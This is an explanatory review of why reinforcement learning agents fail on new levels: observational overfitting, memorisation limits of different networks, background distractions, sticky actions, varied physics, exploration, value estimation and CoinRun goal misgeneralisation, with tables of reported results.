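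$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\ g_\theta(s)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the latent state. The function $f$ produces the invariant features, which look the same in every level, such as the character and monsters in a game. The function $g_\theta$ produces the level-specific features, such as the background, and $h$ combines the two into one observation. In the synthetic experiments, $h$ concatenates them. Both $f$ and $g_\theta$ take the state as input, so the level-specific features also carry information about the state, but they encode it differently in each level.

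Suppose the state of a cart consists of its position $p$ and its velocity $v$, and the best push is $-(p+v)$. In every level, $f$ displays $(p, v)$. In level 1, $g$ displays $(v, -p)$, and in level 2 it displays $(-p, v)$. If $p = 3$ and $v = 1$, the agent receives these four numbers:

| Level | Observation $(o_1, o_2, o_3, o_4)$ | Rule A: push $-(o_1 + o_2)$ | Rule B: push $-(o_3 - o_4)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
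| 1 | $(3, 1, 1, -3)$ | −4 | −4 |
| 2 | $(3, 1, -3, 1)$ | −4 | +4 |

An agent trained only on level 1 earns the same return with either rule. On level 2, an agent using rule B always pushes with the right strength but in the wrong direction. The last two numbers still contain the full state, but the agent has learned to decode them as if it were on level 1.

Any gap in this construction must come from the observation. To see why, take a policy $\pi$ without memory and define $\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid \phi_\theta(s))$, the probability that the agent takes action $a$ when the latent state is $s$ and the level is $\theta$. Playing $\pi$ in level $\theta$ produces the same states and actions, with the same probabilities, as playing $\pi_\theta$ in the original task. If $R$ is the expected return in the original task, then for any two levels

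$$R_\theta(\pi) - R_{\theta'}(\pi) = R(\pi_\theta) - R(\pi_{\theta'}).$$

Both terms on the right involve the same dynamics and rewards, so they can differ only if the observation makes the agent act differently in the same latent state. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) proves the more general case, in which one state can produce several pictures, by averaging over those pictures. A policy that ignores $g_\theta$ acts identically in every level, so its gap is zero.

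Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, adopt the idea of observational overfitting but see no need for a distribution over environments. The dynamics never change, so in their view the agent faces one decision process and fails in parts of that process it hasn't seen. The algebra above works under either description, but the choice affects what counts as a training example. Counting levels makes clear that an agent trained on ten levels has seen only ten versions of $g$, even after millions of frames.

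### Control tasks with ten training levels

Song and colleagues first applied the construction to a linear control problem, which can be analysed exactly, and then to standard control tasks, most of them simulated robots. The state in these tasks is a short list of numbers such as joint positions and velocities. The function $f$ uses a fixed matrix to turn this list into 30 numbers, and $g_\theta$ uses a random matrix, different in each level, to turn the same list into 100 more. The agent receives all 130 numbers without being told which function produced which.

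The agents trained with PPO on ten levels, each defined by a random matrix, and were then tested on new ones. The basic policy was a perceptron with two hidden layers of 128 units each. Generalisation gaps appeared even though the robot and the physics were the same in every level.

The size of the gap depended on the task. Practice on the training levels noticeably raised return on new levels in CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and in Swimmer, where a jointed robot moves through fluid, but not in other tasks. Every task used the same method to construct observations, so the difference must come from the tasks themselves. Presumably, slightly wrong actions reduce return less in some tasks than in others.

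The researchers then kept PPO's settings fixed and varied the network, including its activation, the function that each unit applies to its input. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, while Tanh maps every number to between −1 and 1. Tanh networks generalised better than ReLU networks fairly consistently, and extra Tanh layers improved generalisation further on CartPole. Wider ReLU layers helped on Swimmer.

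In deep Tanh networks, the gradient shrinks as it passes back through many squeezing layers, and on HalfCheetah, a running robot, these networks learned even their training levels poorly. Residual layers avoided this problem by adding a layer's input to its output, which gives the gradient a direct path. With them, deep ReLU networks trained more stably and generalised better, and the slides for the study give HalfCheetah as the example.

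In several tasks, policies with more or wider layers overfitted less, even though their greater capacity to fit ten separate codes might be expected to make overfitting worse. Song and colleagues attribute the improvement to implicit regularisation because the training objective contains no term that favours $f$ over $g_\theta$, but that label doesn't explain how the preference arises. The evidence consists of learning curves for particular combinations of task and activation, so it doesn't show that larger policies always generalise better.

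Song and colleagues suggest that larger networks may help only with observational overfitting, because the earlier maze study by Zhang and colleagues found no such benefit. However, the larger convolutional network in the maze study did generalise slightly better when trained on 100 ordinary levels.

### Pictures that look like nothing

In the next experiment, Song and colleagues turned the state into an image so that the agents could use convolutional networks. They used deconvolutions, which roughly reverse a convolutional network's operation and expand a few numbers into an image. One half of each 84 × 84 image came from $f$ and the other half from $g_\theta$. The images contained the whole state, including velocities, which a single frame of the simulator's own picture of the robot doesn't reveal. They did not resemble any game.

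They compared three networks whose ranking on CoinRun was already known. From worst to best, these were NatureCNN with 600,000 parameters, IMPALA with 622,000 and IMPALA-LARGE with 823,000. IMPALA-LARGE has more residual blocks and more filters in its layers than IMPALA. All three reached the maximum reward on the training levels, and they ranked the same on new levels as they had on CoinRun.

The advantage of the IMPALA networks therefore can't depend entirely on how well they suit the things people draw in games, such as characters and coins. It might still depend on how well they exploit relations between neighbouring pixels, which convolutional networks are built to do. Images produced by deconvolutions have these relations too, and the experiment doesn't test images without them.

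### What the networks can memorise

The most surprising results came from removing $f$ altogether, so that the agent saw only $g_\theta(s)$. No policy can decode every possible $g_\theta$ at once, so the only way to do well in training is to memorise a separate code for each level. In Swimmer, IMPALA-LARGE memorised less than IMPALA despite its greater size. The researchers repeated the test with the linear control problem as the underlying task and found outright failures:

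| Network | Parameters | Memorised | Failed to memorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 600,000 | 30 levels | 50 levels |
| IMPALA | 622,000 | 2 levels | 5 levels |
| IMPALA-LARGE | 823,000 | – | 2 levels |

NatureCNN memorised 30 levels, but IMPALA failed to memorise 5, even though it has slightly more parameters (under 4% more). One would expect the network with more parameters to memorise more.

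A shortage of parameters can't explain these failures. In the linear problem, the state and the action each have about ten numbers, and the best action is a linear function of the state, so the rule for choosing it has about 100 coefficients. Memorising a separate rule for each of two levels takes about 200 coefficients, and IMPALA-LARGE has more than 4,000 times as many parameters. The deconvolutions are linear too, so each level's images vary in only about ten independent ways across thousands of pixels, and a single linear layer should have room for the rules of many levels.

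The IMPALA networks could train on such images, since they reached the maximum reward on the control tasks when $f$ was in the picture. They found a solution that works across levels when one existed, but struggled when they could only memorise. Song and colleagues suggest that the residual blocks cause this, because these blocks are known to provide implicit regularisation in supervised learning.

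In the workshop version, "failed to memorise" means failed within about 2.5 million training steps, and longer training or another learning rate might have produced a different limit. NatureCNN and IMPALA also differ in depth and other design details, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of residual blocks or show that adding parameters to a given network makes it memorise less. In the maze study by Zhang and colleagues, where the agent had to remember random rewards, the larger convolutional network memorised more. Together, the two studies show that parameter count doesn't reliably predict how much a policy will memorise, and the effect of architecture still has to be worked out case by case.

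Bertoin and Rachelson motivate a new remedy with the more traditional view that overparametrisation leads networks to memorise their training data and so generalise poorly. The memorisation tests are evidence against this view as a general claim.

### Larger networks on CoinRun

To see whether these patterns hold in an ordinary game, Song and colleagues trained a range of large networks on 100 CoinRun levels. Most of the networks were designed to classify photographs in the ImageNet collection. The table gives average reward out of a maximum of 10, rounded to the nearest half point.

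| Network | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 10.0 | 6.5 |
| Inception-v4, ShakeShake | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-152, MobileNet-v1, MobileNet-v2, IMPALA-LARGE with batch normalisation | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| NASNet-Mobile | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| NASNet-CIFAR | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| AlexNet, CifarNet | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| VGG-A, VGG-16 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Relational Memory Core | 9.0 | 2.5 |

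Thirteen of the sixteen networks played their training levels perfectly, but their scores on new levels ranged from 3.0 to 6.5, so training return is almost useless for predicting which of them generalise. Depth alone doesn't predict it well either, since ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5. The best of these scores is slightly below the equivalent of about 6.7 that the ordinary IMPALA-CNN earned on new levels in the CoinRun experiments by Cobbe and colleagues, after training on 100 levels. The two studies may differ in training length and other settings, but the table provides no evidence that networks that are better at classifying photographs are better players.

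The network in the last row applies attention, a mechanism for relating different parts of the input to each other, directly to the pixels. The researchers included it to check whether CoinRun is mainly a problem of reasoning about objects. Because it scored poorly, they concluded that much of generalisation in the game depends on having the right convolutional layers. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one attention network, which saw the game at half its normal resolution and didn't fully master its training levels.

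Another experiment varied the width and depth of perceptrons playing CoinRun, with the picture shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels and flattened into a list of 3,072 numbers. Larger perceptrons scored better on test levels, as in several of the control tasks. This setting is harder than the synthetic ones because the dynamics vary between levels and the coin or an obstacle can appear anywhere in the list. The result is consistent with the idea that overparametrisation reduces overfitting. However, these agents trained on unlimited levels, so they had no fixed training set to overfit to, and a higher test score may only mean that a larger perceptron learned the game better.

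### Backgrounds unrelated to progress

Zhang, Wu and Pineau had already proposed benchmarks that change the background, using natural images and video, in 2018. Song and colleagues point out that the backgrounds in such benchmarks correlate only loosely with progress, or not at all, whereas $g_\theta$ is a function of the state. A video of traffic behind a robot, for example, doesn't show where the robot's legs are, so the agent gains nothing by using it.

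An agent can still fail when the background video changes. During training, the network's filters respond to the background as well as to the robot, and its later layers learn to work with that mixture. A different background changes the mixture, which may change the actions. In the Sonic case, the agent uses a feature that stops being useful on new levels, whereas here it has never learned to ignore the background. In both cases, return drops when only the picture changes, but the Sonic failure requires a correlation between scenery and state, while this one can occur simply because the training scenery has too little variety.

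The best-known benchmark of this second kind is the Distracting Control Suite, which Stone and colleagues released in 2021. It adds three distractions to simulated robot tasks: natural videos play behind the robot, its body changes colour, and the camera moves. These tasks remain hard for standard methods. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) reports an average score of 270 out of a possible 1,000 on held-out background videos for soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used alternative to PPO, trained with random image augmentation. But a low score on new videos doesn't by itself show overfitting, because the agent may do almost as badly on the videos it trained with.

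In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested SAC and six related methods with both familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds. They used 14 robot tasks, with still images or videos behind the robot, in grey or in colour. Grey video, the usual choice in earlier work, was hardly more difficult than a clean background, and even plain SAC lost little when the video changed. Coloured video caused a much larger loss. Every method struggled with new still images.

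The results with still images make sense if each background counts as a training example. Each agent trained in front of a single fixed picture, so it had only one example. A video supplies many different frames, and an agent that copes with all of them has had some practice at ignoring the background. The finding about grey video also affects how to read older papers, because a method that did well on grey video may have solved a problem that barely affected the baseline.

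### One visual change at a time

Cherepanov and colleagues built a simple platform game to find out which visual changes harm an agent's performance. The game's dynamics and rewards are fixed, and the experimenter can adjust the background, lighting, colours and sprites separately. They trained PPO agents with one appearance and tested them with another that differed in a single setting, using 34 such pairs with ten runs each. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent got far enough to count as a success.

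| What changed | Pairs | Success with the training appearance | Success with the new appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character's appearance | 5 | 76% | 60% |
| Distracting objects | 6 | 81% | 56% |
| Background | 10 | 90% | 42% |
| Colour of the layout | 1 | 86% | 32% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 82% | 16% |
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 9 | 83% | 11% |

A policy that always runs right and jumps succeeds 59% of the time without looking at the screen, although its return is far worse because it loses points for every jump. Agents that saw a new background, layout colour, lighting effect or filter kept moving but succeeded less often than this policy. With the filters, success fell from 83% to 11% while the average distance covered fell by only 12%, because many agents came close to the finish without reaching it.

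In the background pairs, agents trained with a black background lost 99% of their success rate when tested with purple, lime and indigo ones. Agents trained with red, green and blue backgrounds lost 19% on the same three new colours, so two extra training colours prevented most of the loss. The level-count curves for CoinRun and Procgen also show improvement with variety, but there everything about the levels varies, not just the background colour.

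Changing the background photograph hurt performance less than it did in the robot tasks. Agents trained with one photograph lost 10% of their success when tested with another, and agents trained with three lost none. This may be because the background can scroll as the character moves, so even one photograph may supply many different views.

Cherepanov and colleagues chose the 34 pairs after a pilot study with the same kind of agent, so that the set would include both mild and severe failures. An average over these pairs therefore doesn't estimate how an agent would do after a typical change. They also recorded each run's best result at any point in training, which inflates the success rates for both appearances. The drop includes the effect of a shifted distribution, because an agent trained only on black backgrounds has no purple ones in its training distribution. The gaps in Song and colleagues'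 control tasks don't include this effect, because the training and test levels come from the same random process. Both designs show that the picture causes the failure, but only the control tasks show that the agent fails because it has overfitted to a finite sample.

### Two fixed blocks and one algorithm

The cleanest of these experiments are also the most artificial, because the output of $f$ always occupies the same 30 positions in the observation in the control tasks, and the same half of the observation in the image version. A designer who knows this can easily solve the problem by penalising the first-layer weights applied to $g_\theta$. In the cart example, that would mean penalising the weights on $o_3$ and $o_4$ until only rule A remained. Song and colleagues raised this objection and found that regularising the first layer substantially improved generalisation, so they restricted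 their main experiments to architecture.

In a real game there is no fixed set of weights to penalise, because a cloud can drift across the same pixels that a monster occupied a moment earlier. Success with a first-layer penalty in the synthetic tasks is therefore weak evidence that it would work in games. This objection weakens the other findings less, because the networks were not given the location of the boundary, and the gaps and memorisation failures occurred even though the two parts were so easy to separate.

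In one test, Luo and colleagues removed the fixed blocks by combining a robot's state with random noise and multiplying the result by a random matrix, so that every number the agent received mixed signal and noise. All seven methods did markedly worse as the noise grew stronger. But training and testing used the same matrix and the same kind of noise, so the test measures how hard it is to learn from mixed signals, not how well the agent generalises. The test would be closer to what happens in a game if the mixture changed from level to level.

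The choice of algorithm also limits the conclusions, because the projected control tasks all used PPO. Song and colleagues left open whether larger networks would also help evolution strategies, which improve a policy through random changes to its parameters, or off-policy methods such as Q-learning, which, unlike PPO, reuse data from older policies. Sensitivity to backgrounds is not peculiar to PPO, since SAC, an off-policy method, also failed when the background images were new. But those experiments compared ways of learning a representation rather than network sizes, so they don't extend the findings about overparametrisation beyond PPO.

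## Experiments that isolate other causes

Agents can also fail on new levels without being misled by irrelevant details in the image. To look for other causes, researchers have left the scenery unchanged and varied the reliability of the controls, a robot's weight, the starting position, the reward's location, and how an agent explores and learns to predict return.

### Replaying a sequence of actions

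A memorised sequence of actions works only if the game responds the same way every time. Atari games did this in the Arcade Learning Environment, the usual software for training agents on them, because the original console had no source of randomness and the software started every game in the same state.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested an algorithm called Brute to measure how much an algorithm can depend on a game being deterministic. Brute keeps a tree of every action sequence it has tried, follows the best one found so far and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. Because the game always responds the same way to the same actions, Brute needs to try a sequence only once to learn exactly what it is worth.

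Sticky actions make the controls unreliable. At each time step, the game carries out the agent's chosen action with probability $1-\varsigma$ and repeats the previous action with probability $\varsigma$, which was set to 0.25 in this experiment. If a memorised sequence switches buttons 20 times, the chance that every switch happens on time is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. An agent that watches the screen can notice a delay and adjust.

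The table shows average scores over the last 100 episodes of training, which lasted 50 million frames. DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the value of each action from the screen.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
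| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Brute lost between 62% and 96% of its score in the four games it could play, while DQN never lost more than 11%. Random starting positions are a weaker test because the game is still deterministic after the start, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like Brute still do well.

This experiment used sticky actions in both training and evaluation, so the table shows which learning algorithms depend on a deterministic game, not what a trained network has memorised. In the maze study by Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, the overfitted agents mostly coped with sticky actions at test time, apparently because, unlike Brute, they could steer back to their route after a delay.

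Blanking the screen doesn't affect an agent that purely replays a sequence of actions, but delaying its actions does. Observational overfitting shows the opposite pattern. A network without memory can't purely replay a sequence, because it needs the observation to tell how far along it is. The timer in Sonic provides this information, so an agent that uses the timer to decide when to jump should do worse under both changes.

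### Changed physics

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) varied the physics of six control tasks. The agents received numbers such as positions and speeds, not images. Each task had a default version with fixed physics, a random version that drew new parameters at every reset, and an extreme version with parameters outside the random range. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the default strength was 0.75, the random range was 0.6 to 0.9, and the extreme version used 0.4 to 0.6 or 0.9 to 1.1. Torso density and joint friction varied in the same way.

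The table gives success rates for PPO with a memoryless network. PPO failed to learn the default version of the sixth task, Pendulum. The last column is the geometric mean of the success rates on three tests: agents trained on default physics and tested on random physics, the same agents tested on extreme physics, and agents trained on random physics and tested on extreme physics.

| Task | Trained and tested on default physics | Trained and tested on random physics | Tested outside the training physics |
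|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| HalfCheetah | 97% | 95% | 39% |
| Acrobot | 87% | 73% | 65% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 84% | 90% |
| Hopper | 86% | 40% | 10% |

Hopper's scores of 86% and 40% come from different agents, so the difference between them is not a generalisation gap. The agent in the middle column, which scored 40%, trained on a newly sampled body in each of its 15,000 episodes, so it had no small training set to overfit to. Its low score means that a single policy struggled to control so many different bodies.

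The last column contains the evidence of overfitting to one set of physics. Packer and colleagues report that agents trained on the default version usually did much worse on random physics and worse still on extreme physics. They had chosen the ranges by hand to make such agents struggle on random physics and fail on extreme physics, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how fragile agents are in general. A shift in physics can also make a task easier. In MountainCar, where an agent drives a car up a hill, many of the extreme settings seem to combine a light car with a strong push.

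*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* tests PPO with a small, fixed training set of simulated robots that differ only in their dynamics. PPO overfits to the robots it trains on. Training on a larger set of randomised robots improves performance on unseen ones, which is consistent with the overfitting being caused by too little variety in the physics.

These experiments are the reverse of Song and colleagues' construction, which fixed the dynamics and varied the observation. A policy that read the state correctly would play equally well in every level of that construction, but it might not when the dynamics vary, because the right push can depend on a mass that the agent can't see. Some of the drop may therefore occur because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, even if it has learned everything the training data could teach.

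### Unfamiliar starting states

An agent can also overfit because it trains on too few starting states. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and colleagues kept the physics fixed and varied the number of random seeds an agent trained on. Each seed determines how an episode begins. In Thrower, for example, where a robot arm throws a ball into a box, the seed determines where the box is.

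They tested every agent on 100 new seeds. They then made the test harder in two ways, by multiplying the initial state by up to 100 and by adding random noise to the observations. Returns nearer zero are better.

| Training seeds | Ordinary new starts | Initial state multiplied by 100 | Observation noise, variance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 | −110.3 | −114.8 |
| 2 | −74.6 | −84.8 | −100.0 |
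| 5 | −52.8 | −64.5 | −106.3 |
| 10 | −53.7 | −70.7 | −103.0 |
| 100 | −49.7 | −58.9 | −93.7 |

Training on five seeds was enough for most of the improvement on ordinary new starts, and much of that improvement remained when the starting states were more extreme. Adding noise to the observations removed nearly all of it. The five-seed agent fell to −106, below the two-seed agent and not far above the one-seed agent. Training on varied starts had taught the agents to handle new starts, but not noisy observations.

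The number of training seeds an agent needs to avoid overfitting depends heavily on the task. About ten were enough in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum. When Zhang and colleagues added four decoy boxes to Thrower, along with a number identifying the right one, agents still overfitted with 100 seeds.

CartPole most cleanly separates problems with the observation from other causes of overfitting. Agents that received the cart's state as four numbers showed no overfitting, even with few seeds, while agents that saw the same task as pixels clearly overfitted. The starts and physics were the same, so the form of the input must account for the difference. However, pixels also make the task harder to learn, and CartPole's picture has almost no scenery, so the agents may not have overfitted by relying on an irrelevant feature.

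### Narrow exploration

An agent learns about the situations it visits, and playing well in training may take it through very few situations. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) demonstrated this on a 5 × 5 grid in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. In training, the agent always starts in one corner, four steps from the goal. It receives a reward of 2 for reaching the goal and −0.04 for every other step. In the test, it starts in another corner, eight steps from the goal. The best possible return is 1.88 in training and 1.72 in the test, while an agent that wanders until the 250-step limit gets −10.

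The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the return that will follow each action in each state. They stored these estimates in a table with a separate entry for each action in each square. There was no neural network or scenery, so a poor representation of the observation couldn't cause a failure.

Some agents explored with the common ε-greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random action with probability ε. Others favoured actions they had rarely tried, by choosing the action with the largest value of

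$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated return and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has already tried $a$ in $s$. The bonus grows slowly with $t$, the total number of training steps so far, and $c$ sets its strength.

Both kinds of agent quickly learned the best route in training. Over 100 runs from the new corner, the agents with the bonus reliably found the best route, while the ε-greedy agents did far worse and their results varied widely. Once an ε-greedy agent has found the four-step route, it leaves that route only through random actions, so its estimates for the far side of the grid stay poor. Jiang and colleagues tried ten settings of each rule and reported the one with the best test return, so tuning ε didn't solve the problem.

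The test corner lies outside the training distribution, so this is strictly a failure under distribution shift. Jiang and colleagues argue that something similar happens in Procgen without such a shift. On a new level, the agent makes a mistake, lands in a position that good play on the training levels never reached, and hasn't learned how to recover. They illustrate this with a simplified version of bigfish, a game in which a fish must eat smaller fish and avoid larger ones.

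The grid result may not carry over to Procgen. In the grid, an agent can walk to the test corner during training, but it usually can't reach a new Procgen level from any training level. Exploration can therefore help in Procgen only if the network treats the new states like ones it has visited. *Explore-Go* argues that the benefit there is partly an implicit form of representation learning. If that is right, better exploration may also reduce observational overfitting, so a higher Procgen score doesn't show which problem the exploration solved.

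Exploration can help at test time too. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023), Zisselman and colleagues trained some policies to explore as widely as possible and others to collect reward. The exploring behaviour carried over to new levels, so their method, ExpGen, takes an exploratory step whenever the reward-trained policies disagree about the next action. They suggest that exploration generalises well because it doesn't depend on the reward. But exploring is dangerous where one wrong action can be disastrous, and scores in the game Dodgeball stayed low for every method they knew of.

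This problem differs from the one in the grid, where the agents lacked experience from training. ExpGen's success suggests that an agent on an unfamiliar level often needs to gather information about it before it can act well, however much it explored during training.

An imitation-learning experiment supports this. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) recorded people playing Procgen's maze and heist games, with 20 demonstrations on each of 200 levels. Some players saw the whole screen, while others saw only the character's immediate surroundings and had to search for the goal. Neural networks, all given the whole screen, then learned to copy the players' actions. The networks that copied the searching players did better on new levels.

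Every network received full pictures, so the scenery can't explain the difference. A player who sees the cheese goes straight to it, and a network copying that player has to learn to read an entire maze from 200 examples, whereas a player who can't see the cheese searches in a way that works in most mazes. Zisselman and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss of return, with a term proportional to $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $I$ measures how much information about the level enters the player's decisions and $m$ is the number of levels. Halving $I$ shrinks this term as much as doubling the number of levels, though the bound also grows if players with a restricted view perform worse. The networks learned from recorded actions rather than from reward, so the result shows that exploratory behaviour is easier to generalise from, but not that reinforcement learning agents overfit because they explore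 too little.

### Values that differ between levels

The best action can be the same in two levels that have different values. Suppose two CoinRun levels open with the same layout and running right is correct in both, but one takes 50 steps to finish and the other takes 500. Agents usually give later rewards less weight, multiplying them by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.999, a coin worth 10 has a value of about 9.5 at the start of the short level and 6.1 at the start of the long one. A network can predict both values correctly only if it can tell the levels apart, and the opening screens may differ only in their backgrounds.

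Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that agents overfit when the policy and the value estimate share a network, as they often do. The shared layers learn features that identify levels in order to estimate values, and the policy may then come to depend on those features. Their method, IDAAC, uses separate networks and adds a training objective that discourages the representation from encoding irrelevant properties of the environment. It achieved the best Procgen results at the time, but because it combines two changes, those results alone don't show how much the separate networks contributed.

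In this case, the value targets lead to observational overfitting by encouraging the network to use the clouds. Changing the background would reveal a problem but not its cause. Finding the cause requires keeping the images fixed and changing how the agent learns values.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, did this by giving the critic, the part of the agent that estimates values, an index number for the current training level. The policy's input didn't change. They were concerned with a different effect of level-specific values, which is that they distort the advantages used to train the policy. Let $V_z(s)$ be the value of state $s$ in level $z$, and $\bar V(s)$ the average value that a critic learns if it can't tell the levels apart. For a sampled return $G$, the advantage is then

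$$G - \bar V(s) = \big[G - V_z(s)\big] + \big[V_z(s) - \bar V(s)\big].$$

The last bracket is an error that depends on the level. In one example from Liu and colleagues, two levels share a state with two actions. The first action is better in both levels, with returns of 1 versus 0.9 in the easy level and 0.2 versus 0 in the hard one. Once the policy mostly chooses the first action, the shared value settles near 0.6. The worse action then has an advantage of +0.3 in the easy level, and the better action has an advantage of −0.4 in the hard level, so training on those samples pushes the policy the wrong way. The errors cancel on average, and they prove that in a simple model the agent still reaches the best policy, but it may take a much less direct path.

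A CartPole experiment with two levels tested the mechanism. When both levels had the same gravity, the index made no systematic difference. When one had five times the gravity of the other, agents with the index reached higher and steadier returns. An equally large critic that always received the same index did no better than an ordinary one, so the extra capacity didn't explain the improvement.

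On Procgen, with 200 training levels per game, the better of two designs raised average return on 600 unseen levels by 40.8% relative to the ordinary critic. Return rose from 4.44 to 8.97 on bossfight and from 7.96 to 13.10 on starpilot, but fell slightly on heist and plunder. Return on the training levels also rose, by 24.2% on average. The index therefore helped the agents learn the games in general, so the result is only indirect evidence about overfitting.

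Some of the scores are also suspiciously low. With the ordinary critic, agents averaged 0.24 in heist and 0.53 in miner, whereas Keshari's random player earned 3.15 and 1.17 on easy levels. The agents may have played harder levels, or Liu and colleagues may have made them always take their most probable action during testing, which produced similarly low scores in Keshari's experiments.

Raileanu and Fergus want to keep features that identify the level away from the policy, which is compatible with Liu and colleagues' aim of giving the level's identity to the critic. Liu and colleagues also tried giving the level's identity to the policy in BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough terrain, and return collapsed on both training and new terrains.

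### Learning from the next estimate

The way an agent learns its values may also limit what it can carry from one state to another. The usual method is temporal-difference (TD) learning. After moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receiving reward $r$, the agent updates its estimate by

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The agent doesn't wait to see how the episode ends. It treats its own estimate for the next state as part of the answer, which researchers call bootstrapping.

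Suppose a corridor of five squares leads to a coin worth 10, with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 1$ and all estimates starting at 0. After the first walk down the corridor the estimates are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and after the second they are 0, 0, 0, 9 and 10. The correct values are 6.6, 7.3, 8.1, 9 and 10, which change gradually from square to square. Early in training, though, the estimates jump sharply between two neighbouring squares that may look almost the same, and a network that fits this jump has to learn to give them very different values.

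Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, studied this through interference, the effect of learning about one state on the estimates for another. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the losses $L_1$ and $L_2$ at two states. A small gradient step on the first changes the loss at the second approximately as follows:

$$L_2(w - \alpha g_1) \approx L_2(w) - \alpha\, g_1^\top g_2.$$

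If the inner product $g_1^\top g_2$ is positive, learning about one state also reduces the error at the other. If it is zero, learning about one does not affect the other, as in a lookup table. The thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that a network with no interference can't extrapolate to new states, while one with a lot of interference may still extrapolate wrongly.

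Bengio and colleagues found that TD learning easily leads to low interference, and that lower interference went with a larger generalisation gap. The effect seemed reversed in supervised learning. They suspect the cause is bootstrapping, which reduced interference in their experiments. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds a theoretical explanation, in which TD learning first fits the parts of the value function that change abruptly between states. In its experiments, value-based agents such as DQN updated their estimates much like a lookup table, whereas in agents trained with policy gradients, an update on one state had a larger effect on the policy at others.

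This could help explain why value-based methods had long done worse than policy-gradient methods on generalisation benchmarks. The problem can be overcome, though, because Jiang and colleagues report that a value-based agent they built to seek out states where several value estimates disagree matched or beat the best methods on Procgen. They attribute the gain to exploration. For PPO, the findings about TD learning directly concern only the value estimates, although the policy could also be affected if it shares layers with them.

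So far, the evidence linking interference to the generalisation gap is largely correlational. A stronger test would be to train two agents on identical data, one with bootstrapped targets and one with complete returns, and compare their performance on new levels. Because the data would be the same, neither scenery nor exploration could explain a difference in performance.

### A cue that never fails in training

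In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on these levels and then tested them with the coin in a random accessible place. Agents often missed the coin and ran on to the end of the level. They could still avoid the obstacles, but they had learned to pursue the wrong goal.

The experimenters tested whether the coin attracted the agents at all by measuring how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by chance. Agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than chance would predict, so the coin seems to have had some influence. *CoinRun* (2023) gives a more sceptical account. Its standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper offers better skill at avoiding monsters and lava as a plausible explanation for the difference, and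 also reports that the agent ran right past the coin.

This failure need not produce a generalisation gap in the usual test. The generator always puts the coin next to the right-hand wall, so a policy that seeks the coin and an equally skilful one that runs to the wall earn the same return on the training levels and on new levels from the same generator.

More levels of the same kind therefore don't help. The agent in *CoinRun* had trained on 100,000 levels, many more than the 16,000 with which Cobbe and colleagues had nearly closed the generalisation gap, but every additional level fit both rules equally well. In observational overfitting, the misleading feature varies between levels, so an agent trained on enough of them can learn to ignore it.

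A modest change to the training distribution can make a large difference. In the 2021 experiments, agents failed less often when a larger share of their training coins was placed randomly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. These agents could find coins anywhere in the level, even outside that region. Even this limited spread breaks the link between the coin and the wall, because an agent that runs past the coin no longer earns the reward.

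The rightward bias doesn't fit the definition of observational overfitting, because the wall is part of the layout and looks and works the same way in training and test. Repainting the background wouldn't show whether the agent is heading for the wall or the coin, so the experimenter has to move the coin.

### How much the experiments explain

In their undated slides, Song and colleagues wrote that there was "no clear conceptual framework" for overfitting in grid worlds and other tasks without rich images. They wondered whether timing was involved, for example when an agent expects an event at a particular time. They also wanted a clear way to build a benchmark for each cause.

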